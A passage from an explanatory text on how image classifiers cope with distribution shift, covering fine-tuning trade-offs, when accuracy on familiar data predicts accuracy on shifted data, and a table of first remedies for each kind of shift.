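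Fine-tuning can undo part of this advantage. When the CLIP team fitted a new last layer to ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared fine-tuning all the weights with fitting only the last layer, across ten shifts. Fine-tuning all the weights was 2 points better on unshifted data but 7 points worse on shifted data. Fitting the last layer first and then fine-tuning all the weights beat plain fine-tuning by about 1 point on unshifted data and 10 on shifted data. The chest X-ray models that did better on patients with drains show that pretraining does not remove shortcuts either.

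### When accuracy on familiar data is a good guide

The network that does best on familiar data is often also the best on shifted data, which is useful to a team that cannot test on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many networks' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data. The points followed a straight line for several shifts, including satellite images from new years and regions.

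The line is straight only when accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, which converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 97.7% becomes 2. On the CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the best network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, or from 2.14 to 1.70 in probits. The older method's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, or from 1.06 to 0.62. Both fell by about 0.45 probits, so a network with 92% accuracy on the old test set would be expected to score about 83% on the new one.

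This relationship describes the shift gap but does not remove it. It also fails in several circumstances.

- **The shortcut reverses or disappears.** In Zech's pneumonia study, the networks with the highest scores on familiar hospital systems had the lowest in Indiana.
- **The labels are noisy.** *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, and that more data may not repair it.
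- **The comparison goes beyond the networks that do best on familiar data.** Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found inverse correlations on real datasets, including images of tissue from different hospitals. They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they had kept only those networks.

Similar average accuracy can also hide large differences in accuracy between groups. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, which compared ways of choosing training subsets on ten datasets. In Fazla and Hashemi's 2026 results, two networks trained on different tenths of Waterbirds had average accuracies of 96.7% and 96.8% but worst-group accuracies of 62.2% and 90.4%.

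Benchmarks can make accuracy on familiar data look like a more dependable guide to accuracy on shifted data than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test of reliance on shortcuts should not show a strong positive correlation between the two, because a network that uses the shortcut should do better on familiar data and worse on shifted data. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined do show one, which may partly explain why ordinary training did so well in DomainBed.

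Accuracy on data like the training data is therefore a reasonable way to choose between networks when the new data differ mildly and the networks are unlikely to rely on a strong shortcut. Otherwise, even a few hundred labelled examples from the new source are a better guide. The table lists the first remedy to try for each kind of shift.

| Shift | Remedy to try first | Data needed | Main risk |
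|---|---|---|---|
| A known shortcut fails | Last-layer retraining, or group DRO with a strong regulariser | A balanced held-out set, or group labels for all the data | It protects only the groups someone has named, and average accuracy may fall |
| An unknown shortcut fails | High learning rate, whitening or a selected subset | No group labels for training, but some test data where the shortcut fails | The method may suppress useful features |
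| Noise, blur or weather | Varied augmentation such as AugMix | The existing training data | Accuracy may fall on a different corruption |
| A new visual style | DeepAugment with AugMix, stylised images or broader pretraining | The existing data, or a model pretrained on many styles | Accuracy on ordinary images may fall slightly |
| Missing kinds of case | More varied data, then one or two regularisers | New levels, patients or places, not more examples of the old ones | Anything that never varies can still become a shortcut |
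| A new domain | Broad pretraining, careful fine-tuning and weight averaging | Several training domains, and another for the final test | Fine-tuning may erode what pretraining taught |
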